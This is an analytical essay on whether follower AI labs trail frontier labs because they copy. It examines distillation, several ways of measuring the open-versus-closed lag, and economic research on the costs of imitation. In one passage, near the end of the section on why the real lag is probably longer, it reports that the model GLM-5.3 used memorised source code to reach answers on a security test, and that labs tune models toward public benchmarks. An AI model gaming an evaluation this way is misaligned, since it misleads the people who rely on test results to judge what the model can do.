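# Do follower AI labs lag because they copy? The evidence on distillation, shared research and catch-up

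## What follower labs can take from the frontier

For several years a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have built the most capable large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These companies are frontier labs, meaning developers whose best model is at or near the highest measured capability at the time. A follower lab reaches the same capability level later, and its lag is the time in between. Many follower labs are Chinese, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, and most of the debate concerns them. Mistral in France and the Allen Institute for AI in the United States are also followers.

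Follower labs have far less computing power ("compute") than the labs ahead of them, yet they stay close. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones in late 2026, although the US has roughly 16 times China's AI compute. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. More compute generally yields better models, so one might expect a shortage this large to leave follower labs more than six months behind. Many commentators attribute the short lag to copying, but they tend to conflate two claims.

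### Two claims about copying

The two claims are that follower labs are behind because they copy and that they would be further behind if they didn't.

Whether a lab needs to copy to keep up and whether copying keeps it behind are separate questions, as bicycle racing shows. A rider who stays close behind another meets less wind and saves energy, which cyclists call drafting. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the word for everything that Chinese labs gain by following American ones. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla each ride one length behind the leader of a different race. Anna is weaker than her leader and would lose several minutes without drafting, but drafting is not what keeps her in second place. Ben is as strong as his leader but drafts out of caution. He would be level if he rode on his own, so he is behind because he drafts. Carla needs to draft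 today because she has drafted in every race for years and never built up the strength to ride in front. Drafting helps her keep up, but it is also why she is behind. All three riders are the same distance behind their leaders, so measuring the lag cannot by itself show whether a follower needs to draft or is behind because it does.

Carla's case also shows that the claims involve different comparisons. Whether a lab would be further behind without copying depends on what would happen if it lost access to frontier models now, whereas whether it is behind because it copies depends on what it would be like after years of doing its own research instead. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports another popular analogy, in which the follower is a water-skier who may briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. Because a water-skier has no engine,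 the analogy assumes that the follower could never lead, which is the point in dispute.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 not to train its models on the outputs of rivals' models, a practice known as distillation. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that distillation can keep closing the gap but makes it hard to move ahead. He also acknowledged that going without it was causing ByteDance to fall behind, Hindustan Times reported. Some employees see the refusal as one reason the company's models trail those of other Chinese labs, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 in *AI競爭白熱化！張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」*.

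Zhu Wenjia, who leads post-training work at ByteDance, explained the long-term harm of distillation in a December speech, which IT之家 printed in *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026). He said that if a team adds a few trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good distilled data late in training, the model improves so quickly that the team can no longer tell whether its earlier work was good, so it loses the feedback it would have used to develop its own method.

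This is testimony from a company defending a costly choice, and ByteDance is a poor test case because it also differs from its Chinese rivals in keeping almost all its models closed. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has a similar interest. In Semafor's *Mustafa Suleyman's case against open-source AI shortcuts*, he calls distillation a shortcut that often leads to a dead end, while promoting Microsoft's own models as free of it. Nor is the teacher's ability a strict ceiling, since a student model can pass its teacher, at least when the same company controls both and the teacher's next version is late. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits much of this to good internal distillation from Opus.

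### The stages of building a model

A follower can borrow something different at each stage of a model's development. The longest stage is usually pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the developer corrects the network's weights, or parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. A developer's training text is hard for rivals to match. Zhu cited industry guesses that frontier labs now pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times what Chinese companies use, and that other models may have written at least half of that text. He said a lab might have to generate 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion usable ones.

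Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, writes software and uses tools. Part of it is imitation, in which the developer collects good answers and trains the model to reproduce them. The other part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. RL can find solutions that nobody has written down, but it takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate all those attempts. American firms now use more than half of their compute for RL and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times.

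Before the final training run, a lab trains many smaller or shorter versions of the model to find out which network design, data mixture and settings work, and whether they still work at larger scale. Epoch AI finds that most compute spending at AI labs goes to these experiments rather than final runs. A follower that already knows the outcome of an experiment can in principle skip it. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that what they learn from others replaces only part of this work.

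### What each kind of borrowing saves

A follower can take five things from the labs ahead of it: the knowledge that something is possible, published methods, open weights and code, people with know-how, and the outputs of frontier models.

A lab cannot release a product without showing other labs that it is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has made a breakthrough, others know that the effort can succeed and put their own people on it. DeepSeek may owe its present business to this. A source told AI Under Heaven that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the company was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, settled on language models after seeing the launch. That account comes from one unnamed person, but the general point does not depend on it. Knowing what is possible helps a lab with little compute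 avoid spending it on a direction that leads nowhere, though the lab still has to work out how to achieve the same result.

Followers can learn some methods from papers and technical reports, which can spare them months of trial and error over, for example, the design of the network. They still have to build each method into their own systems, check that it helps there, and train a new model. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the frontier would advance in the meantime. Followers publish methods too. In late 2024 ByteDance published Hyper-Connections, a way of widening the channel through which information passes between a network's layers, and DeepSeek developed it further for its V4 model. Frontier labs read the same papers, so a published method narrows the lag only if followers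 gain more from it than leaders do.

A follower can skip pre-training by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further, though its data and training code may remain secret. The follower then pays only for the post-training that suits its product. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that even prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Open code also saves engineering time. ByteDance's VeRL, a software framework for running RL efficiently, became a standard tool across the industry after the company released it in 2024. Open weights are of limited help in catching up, because the strongest frontier models are closed and the downloaded model is usually behind already. Without the original data and training recipe, the lab also cannot easily repeat the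 pre-training at a larger scale.

Researchers who change employers take with them some of the accumulated research judgement and engineering experience that papers leave out. Zhu counts both among the frontier labs' main advantages. A little more spreads through conversation, including at San Francisco house parties, according to ChinaTalk. A new hire can steer a team away from experiments that have already failed elsewhere, but doesn't bring chips or data. Hiring may even favour the leaders. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, but frontier labs also hire from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that frontier labs pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power.

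The five do not cover everything. The post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the US, and includes smuggled chips, espionage and purchased RL environments in the second. An RL environment is a set of tasks and the software that scores attempts at them. Frontier labs pay a premium for new ones, and vendors often sell them for much less some months later, so a lab can save money by waiting.

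### Distillation, strict and loose

Training on a frontier model's outputs is the most disputed of the five, partly because "distillation" has two meanings.

The term comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to compress a large model, or a group of models, into a small one that would be cheap to run. Their starting point was that a model's knowledge is the mapping it has learned from inputs to outputs, not the particular values of its weights, so that a network of a different size can acquire the same knowledge. A classifier gives each possible class i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

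qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In distillation, a large model, the teacher, labels each training example with a probability for every possible answer, and a small model, the student, learns to match them. The probabilities of the wrong answers contain information about how the teacher generalises. A picture of a BMW, for example, has a tiny chance of being taken for a garbage truck, but a much larger one than of being taken for a carrot. Since such small probabilities hardly affect training, Hinton and his co-authors bring the probabilities closer together by raising the temperature, T, which is normally 1. If the teacher gives a handwritten 2 one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, then at T = 20 the 3 becomes half as probable as the correct digit and the 7 about a third as probable, so the student can learn from both.

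On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. In another trial, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely. They chose the size of that correction on the test data, which inflates the figure. The smaller network had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

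For a language model, the classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary, so a student in this strict sense would see the probability of every possible next token at every step. Customers of a closed model use it through an API, a connection over which their software sends prompts and receives text, and Interconnects notes that these services do not expose the information that strict distillation needs. People now use "distillation" for a simpler process, which RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) defines as training a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. The follower sends prompts, stores the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. Some writers stretch the term to cover using a frontier model as a judge that scores another model's attempts during RL, as Sokhansanj (2026) does in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. The think tank CNAS (2026) reserves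 "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary, though the training is the same.

Distilling a model gives a lab less than stealing its weights would. A thief with the weights can run the model the same day, with all its abilities. A lab that distils the model, as Sokhansanj stresses, never has access to its internals. It collects a large amount of the model's text, must train a model of its own on that text, and can pass on only the behaviour that its prompts happened to bring out.

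The text can still be very useful. A frontier model's answers reflect what it learned through costly RL, and a follower that trains on them avoids paying for most of the failed attempts. Labs that cannot buy enough chips can also use an API to generate and clean training data on the frontier company's machines. Interconnects is more sceptical about how much this helps, because outputs from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and researchers have to work out why case by case. RL at scale also requires the model to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, likewise concludes that distillation neither reproduces a leading model's full capabilities nor removes the need for advanced computing power.

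### Rival explanations of the lag

Copying is one candidate among several for why followers trail by the amount they do.

Having less compute may be enough to explain why follower labs are behind. It can also explain why a large shortage puts them only months behind, since each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the step before. If frontier labs doubled the compute behind their best models every four months (an invented rate), a rival with a quarter as much would be two doublings, or eight months, behind. The actual ratio is uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, a much smaller difference than sixteenfold.

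Depending on frontier outputs would itself cause a lag, because a lab cannot train on a model's answers until it has access to the model. Of the explanations here, only this one supports the claim that followers are behind because they copy.

Slower independent research is a third possibility. Labs with less compute can run fewer experiments. Zhu also concedes that by the second half of 2024 the frontier labs had already bet on giving models more time to think before answering. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs' published innovations are genuine.

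Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese labs appear to release theirs quickly. The gap between public release dates therefore understates how far Chinese labs are behind, by about two months in ChinaTalk's estimate.

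## How far behind follower labs are, and how the lag is measured

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models between two and seven months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide partly because the tests differ and partly because two researchers can start from the same scores and compute lags that differ by months.

Almost all estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only roughly matches the division between follower and frontier labs. For example, the open group includes gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, a frontier lab, but excludes Qwen3-Max, a closed model from Alibaba, a follower.

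### From a score to a number of months

To compute a lag, a researcher needs scores that put all the models on one scale. They come from a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, or from an index that combines several benchmarks. Suppose a follower releases a model on date D and it scores S. The researcher finds T, the earliest date on which a closed model with a score of S or more was available, and subtracts:

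lag = D − T

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released on 4 November 2026. The first closed model to score at least as high, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier, so Kimi's lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows by a day every day between follower releases, it is lowest on release day, and an average over all days is higher.

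A capability gap is the difference in score on a single date. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points on the index Raschka used and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31. When a frontier lab releases a stronger model, the gap widens the same day, but the lag does not jump because the follower's score still matches the same older model.

The size of a gap also depends heavily on the index. Kimi scores 8% below the leader on the index Raschka uses, which comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites another of the company's indexes, on which the leader scores 65 points and Kimi scores 47, or 28% less.

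### Why four months and eight points do not match

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI finds that from 1 January to 28 May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed model, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. In a separate analysis, it finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9), which is longer than the measured four-month lag.

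Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding that a follower has caught up. For each day in the period, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and looks for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It randomly resamples its benchmark results many times, recomputes every model's score each time, and treats the follower as having caught up if the open-weight model scores higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. A follower can therefore count as matching a model that is probably better. When Epoch instead requires the best estimate of the follower's score to be higher than that of the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months.

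Under the lenient rule, worse measurement shortens the measured lag. If the scores were so noisy that nobody could tell any two models apart, the rule would give a lag of zero. Six months is therefore the better estimate of how far behind the followers probably were, and four months is closer to a lower bound. The stricter rule tends to overstate the lag. Frontier labs release many models, and the first one to reach a given score probably scored a little too high by chance, which makes T too early.

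The rest of the difference arises because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had held the record among closed models since August 2025 with a score of 150.0, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5 on 18 November. No closed model had reached Kimi's score before then, so the stricter rule puts Kimi five months behind. If the frontier had climbed steadily between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it would have passed 151.6 in late September, and Kimi would have been nearly seven months behind.

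OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6 came out. The gap in points grew from 6.1 to 7.8, and the lag grew by three days.

Epoch can score only models with enough public test results. Its table has no ECI for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out four days after Kimi K2.6, so Epoch's average may leave out a strong open-weight model.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have used different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the simple formula to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and includes only the 23 of 324 open-weight models that beat every earlier one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills, both on narrow tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) also measures hacking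 skills, using a version of the ECI.

Two tests involve less familiar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one on furniture assembly, in which models reason about 60 photos from three IKEA builds. The other, WeirdML, is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* traces WeirdML results back to 2023.

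| Date | Source | Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | WeirdML | Over 12 months to match GPT-4; o1-preview still unmatched after 11 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average (7 points) |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (8 points) |
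| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

These figures are mixed on whether followers are getting closer. Epoch's average lag rose by a month between its two studies, but the choice of rule alone changes the 2026 figure by two months. On hacking, AISI found a lag of six to ten months in earlier internal tests, and its 2026 figure is shorter. Barry's figure for a newer open-weight model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, is at the upper end of AISI's range, though the two use different tests.

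The clearest decline is in yaroslavvb's series, where the lag falls from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. The 9.8-month figure is doubtful, because it depends on matching V3 with Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. Epoch AI's scores from October 2025 put V3 well above Claude 3 Opus. In those scores, the first closed models to beat V3 were OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which came out only three and a half months before it. Two reasonable indexes therefore give lags for V3 that differ by more than six months. yaroslavvb also warns that the index behind the series uses today's hard tests, on which early models score so low that their order is noisy.

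Tom's Hardware warned in November 2026 that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind as access to chips and frontier outputs tightened. Raschka's figures from early December do not yet show a lag that long for Kimi. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days (about six months) behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

### Do followers catch up faster each time?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that using a single index over several years is a mistake, because developers design each benchmark for the models of its day and lose interest once models master it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and choose new tests for each. Within each era, they scale the results on each test so that the best is 100, then average the tests with equal weight. They then measure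 how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era.

The first era was about training larger models. Its closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 75.7 points. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 with 86. The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, the first OpenAI model that spent a long time reasoning before it answered. DeepSeek's R1 came within 12.1 points of the frontier in January 2025, and an updated R1 closed the gap that May, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The third era is about agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

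Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era, but this depends on which models they compare. If the first era is counted from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to outside developers, catching up took nearly 17 months in that era, then 8.5 and 4.8 months in the next two, roughly halving each time. The team starts the third era with Opus 4.5 because most experts consider it the first reliable agent, rather than for its scores, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the firm's own agent tests. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the time fell by only about 30%, from 8.5 months to six.

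The first interval is uncertain too. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by ten points, so a weaker open-weight model may have passed it earlier. On Epoch's index, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was already well above GPT-3.5 Turbo in June 2024, more than six weeks before Llama 3.1 405B came out.

Changing the test can reverse the result for a whole era. On WeirdML, the updated R1, which closed the reasoning gap by SemiAnalysis's measure, was still behind o1, and no other open-weight model had matched o1-preview by the late summer of 2025. The method also fixes the target at the start of the era. OpenAI had already released the stronger o3 when the updated R1 came out, so matching o1-preview did not mean matching the frontier.

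Three intervals are too few to establish a rate. Another halving would cut the catch-up time to about 2.4 months, less than the roughly three months Epoch allows for a single training run. The evidence does support the weaker claim that matching the first models of a new kind took well over a year in 2023 and 2024 and about half a year in 2026.

### Why the real lag is probably longer

Cloutier and colleagues point out that labs can train towards public benchmarks by building reinforcement-learning tasks that closely resemble the tests. This shortens the measured lag only if followers do it more than frontier labs. Epoch thinks they probably do, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen. The SemiAnalysis writers have a similar impression from their own work. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude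 Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily use, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

The lag also seems to depend on a task's length and novelty. AISI found that on narrow hacking tasks GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On the longer cyber ranges, it was only about as good as Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of seven months. The furniture test gives a similar lag of seven months, but it is a small sample of visual reasoning, with photos from only three builds.

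Memory can also inflate a score. The security company Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can reveal the changes. This sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the result casts doubt on such tests in general but doesn't show that followers gain more from memory than frontier labs do.

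Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies. A fault in the host's software can lower a model's score and make followers look worse than they are.

Public scores also leave out frontier models that nobody outside the lab can use. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic waited 114 days between finishing Mythos, its strongest model at the time, and releasing Fable 5. Counting from the end of training would add four to seven months to the lag in such cases, minus any time the follower waited before releasing its own model. These delays are among the longest, so they far exceed the two months that ChinaTalk adds for the typical difference. Such delays make the lag longer than it looks, but the GPT-4 case shows that they are not new, so they are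 not necessarily making it grow.

### Does a steady lag point to copying?

Some American commentators see the regularity of the lag as evidence that Chinese labs rely on distillation. In *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) observes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. He argues that independent research would not produce such a consistent gap, but that distillation would, because Chinese labs would release models trained on each American model's outputs some months after it came out. He adds that China lacks the chips and concentration of talent to keep up otherwise, and that without distillation the American lead might be far larger than seven months.

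The lag is only roughly steady. In Raschka's data, leading open-weight models came out about two to six months behind. A regular release schedule would also keep the average lag fairly constant whatever method the followers used, because the count restarts with each new model.

Even a perfectly steady lag would not single out copying, since a steady shortage of compute predicts the same curve. If the frontier labs double their compute at a constant rate and a follower always has 1/r as much, its lag is the time that they need for log₂(r) doublings:

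lag = doubling time × log₂(r)

If r stays the same, so does the lag, even though both labs keep improving and the follower copies nothing. Mahmood himself cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google, which is a reason to expect a shortage of compute. We could tell the two explanations apart if the frontier stopped advancing, because a lab that was short only of compute would eventually catch up.

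Epoch's estimates of training compute are consistent with a roughly constant ratio between leading and follower labs. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about eight times as much compute as DeepSeek's V3 (December 2024), and OpenAI's GPT-5 used about eleven times as much as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026). This evidence is thin because Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative and has no estimate for most recent frontier models.

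A constant compute ratio also explains why the lag is steady better than why it is short. If compute doubled every four months (again an invented rate), a follower with an eighth of the leader's compute would be a year behind, about twice Epoch's stricter estimate. Unless compute grows much faster than that, followers must be getting more out of each unit of compute than the formula assumes. This could come from their own engineering, published research or distillation, and we can't tell which from the steadiness of the lag.

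Labs with plenty of compute can also lag. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 40% more compute than Epoch estimates was used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month earlier. Meta still trailed by 71 days on Raschka's measure. Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of data centres, was almost six months behind when it released Ergo.

If Chinese progress depended on distilling each new American model, withholding a model should delay the follower. Anthropic came close to testing this in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to build complete software exploits on its own, but gave access only to selected cyber defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), written by Anthropic researchers, reported that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 could do the same. The restriction evidently did not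 hold Zhipu back for long, but Zhipu could have learned from GPT-5.5 instead, which AISI found to be a similarly large advance in hacking and which went on sale to developers that same April. GLM-5.3 may also be worse at building exploits than Mythos Preview.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a simpler explanation of the model's results: Zhipu AI is very good at this work and has done it longer than almost anyone. Researchers at Tsinghua University released the first GLM in March 2021. Its much larger successor, GLM-130B, came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, so the company's skill cannot have begun with distilling ChatGPT. But a team with that much experience would also be unusually quick to use a rival's published method or a rival model's answers.

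## Why following costs less than leading

A lab that reproduces a known result usually spends less than the lab that produced it first, because it can skip much of the work that failed. Economists measured this saving in other industries long before the debate about AI. They have also argued that a firm can't rely on it indefinitely, because the firm needs to do its own research to make use of other people's.

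### What imitation costs in other industries

In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of the cost of imitating new products. They studied 48 recent products from large chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. They counted all costs from applied research to building the factory and starting sales, plus the cost of getting around any patent. They measured imitation time from the start of applied research to the product's launch.

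In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield estimates that imitation cost 65% as much as innovation on average and took 70% as long. For about half of the 48 products, though, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, but the figures for the other 14 are the innovating firms' own estimates.

About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop. Often this was because the innovator had better know-how, meaning technical information gained from long experience with related products. Patents don't disclose this know-how, and rivals can't easily get it for some time.

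Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, finds that much of the variation in imitation costs depends on a few features of the product, including the share of the innovator's costs that went on research. An imitator can skip some of the research but still has to build a factory, so it should save most where research is the largest expense. Since AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments, following may be cheaper in AI than Mansfield's average suggests, unless frontier labs' know-how is unusually hard to get.

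Frontier labs protect their methods mainly through secrecy, and Mansfield's results suggest that this can work better than patents. According to the firms, a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11%. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and quicker, because the firm would have had to reveal its secrets.

But secrets leak. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a development decision within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Some of this information probably spreads through conversation. Von Hippel points out in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) that much specialised know-how is unpublished, so an engineer who lacks it must either develop it or ask someone who has it, often an employee of a competitor.

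How far behind an imitator finishes depends on when it starts as well as on how fast it works:

lag = innovator's head start + imitation time − innovation time

Suppose an innovator needs 36 months to develop a product and a rival needs 70% of that, or about 25 months. If the rival starts when the product goes on sale, it will be 25 months behind. If it hears about the project in month 15 and starts at once, it will finish in month 40, four months behind. The work would probably take longer than 25 months if the rival started that early, because it could not yet examine the finished product. Still, a lag of a few months does not prove that a follower waited for the leader's product and copied it, because the follower may have learned early on what the leader was working on.

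The best open-weight models now match frontier models in about half a year, less time than the details of a new product took to leak in Mansfield's study. Either know-how spreads faster in AI than it did among the firms Mansfield studied, or follower labs can match a model without knowing in detail how it was made.

### Why followers still need their own research

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, assume that firms do research partly to learn from competitors and universities. On that assumption, a follower that saved money by doing no research would be less able to use other firms' results. Research builds what *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) calls a firm's absorptive capacity, which is its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, much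 as students who have learned one programming language find it easier to learn another.

In simplified form, their model is:

new knowledge = own research + a × (rivals' leaked findings + knowledge from outside the industry)

Here *a* is absorptive capacity, the fraction of the available outside knowledge that the firm uses. The firm's own research produces discoveries and also raises *a*, which helps the firm learn more from others. The size of this second benefit depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to use. If anyone could use it without special expertise, doing research would not raise *a* at all.

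In distillation, a follower lab trains its model on a frontier model's answers. These answers are close to ready-made training data, and the lab can collect them without understanding how the frontier model works. But it probably takes research experience to work out why a strong model's answers sometimes make the model trained on them worse.

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe absorptive capacity directly, so they tested a consequence of it. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it when there is more outside knowledge that is hard to use. Cohen and Levinthal combined data on research spending in 1,719 business units of 318 American firms with a survey in which research managers rated how relevant various sciences were to their industry. Basic science is harder to apply than applied science because it is less tailored to a firm's needs. Firms spent a larger share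 of their sales on research where basic science was more relevant, but not where applied science was.

In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms in industries with more leakage spent more on research, although economists usually expect leaks to discourage research because competitors share the benefits. This result was not quite statistically significant under one of the estimation methods. All of this evidence concerns what manufacturers spent in the 1970s, not how much they learned. It is consistent with the theory but doesn't show how large the effect is.

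The theory also predicts that a firm can fall behind permanently, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field no longer notices which new developments are important, so it sees no reason to resume. If it does notice, returning takes more investment, because the firm lacks the earlier knowledge that would have made the new developments easier to learn. Hiring experts helps only partly, since they need time to learn how the firm works and what it needs. Aghion and Jaravel apply the idea of absorptive capacity to countries, to study why some economies converge and others diverge.

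In the cycling example, Carla faces lockout after years of riding behind someone else. AI Under Heaven cites the Soviet chip industry as a precedent. According to Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, a Soviet official gave engineers a smuggled Texan chip and told them to copy it exactly, and Miller argues that such copying condemned the USSR to second place. The comparison with Chinese AI is loose, as AI Under Heaven partly concedes, because Chinese labs have made important innovations themselves, such as DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which makes models more efficient.

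In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, has more recently made the narrower criticism that Chinese research breakthroughs have optimised AI models but have not developed the principles underneath them. If he is right, Chinese labs can understand and apply outside research but have used that ability mostly to do known things more cheaply.

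### The shortest known path

The first lab to reach a result has to search for it and pays for every failed attempt. A follower can use the most direct method anyone has found so far, and even a vague hint about that method can save it a lot of work.

Suppose a frontier lab wants to make its models better at long tasks. It has three ideas, each with 20 possible implementations, and only one of the 60 combinations works. If the lab tries them one by one in random order, it will need 30.5 experiments on average. A follower that learns only which idea worked has 20 combinations left and needs 10.5 experiments on average. If a technical report narrows the choice to four combinations, the follower needs 2.5, and with the full recipe it needs one. In this example, learning the right idea saves 20 experiments, while going from the technical report to the full recipe saves only 1.5. A frontier lab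 that keeps its recipe secret may therefore protect little of its advantage once rivals know which idea works.

How much money this saves depends on how the frontier lab divides its compute between experiments and the final training run. Let *e* be the share that goes to experiments and *s* the share of those experiments that a follower can skip. If everything else costs the two labs the same, then:

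cost of following ÷ cost of leading = 1 − e × s

The following table assumes, for illustration, that experiments take 80 of every 100 units of the leader's compute.

| Experiments the follower skips | Spent on experiments | Spent on the final run | Total cost (leader = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 25% | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 75% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 0 | 20 | 20 |

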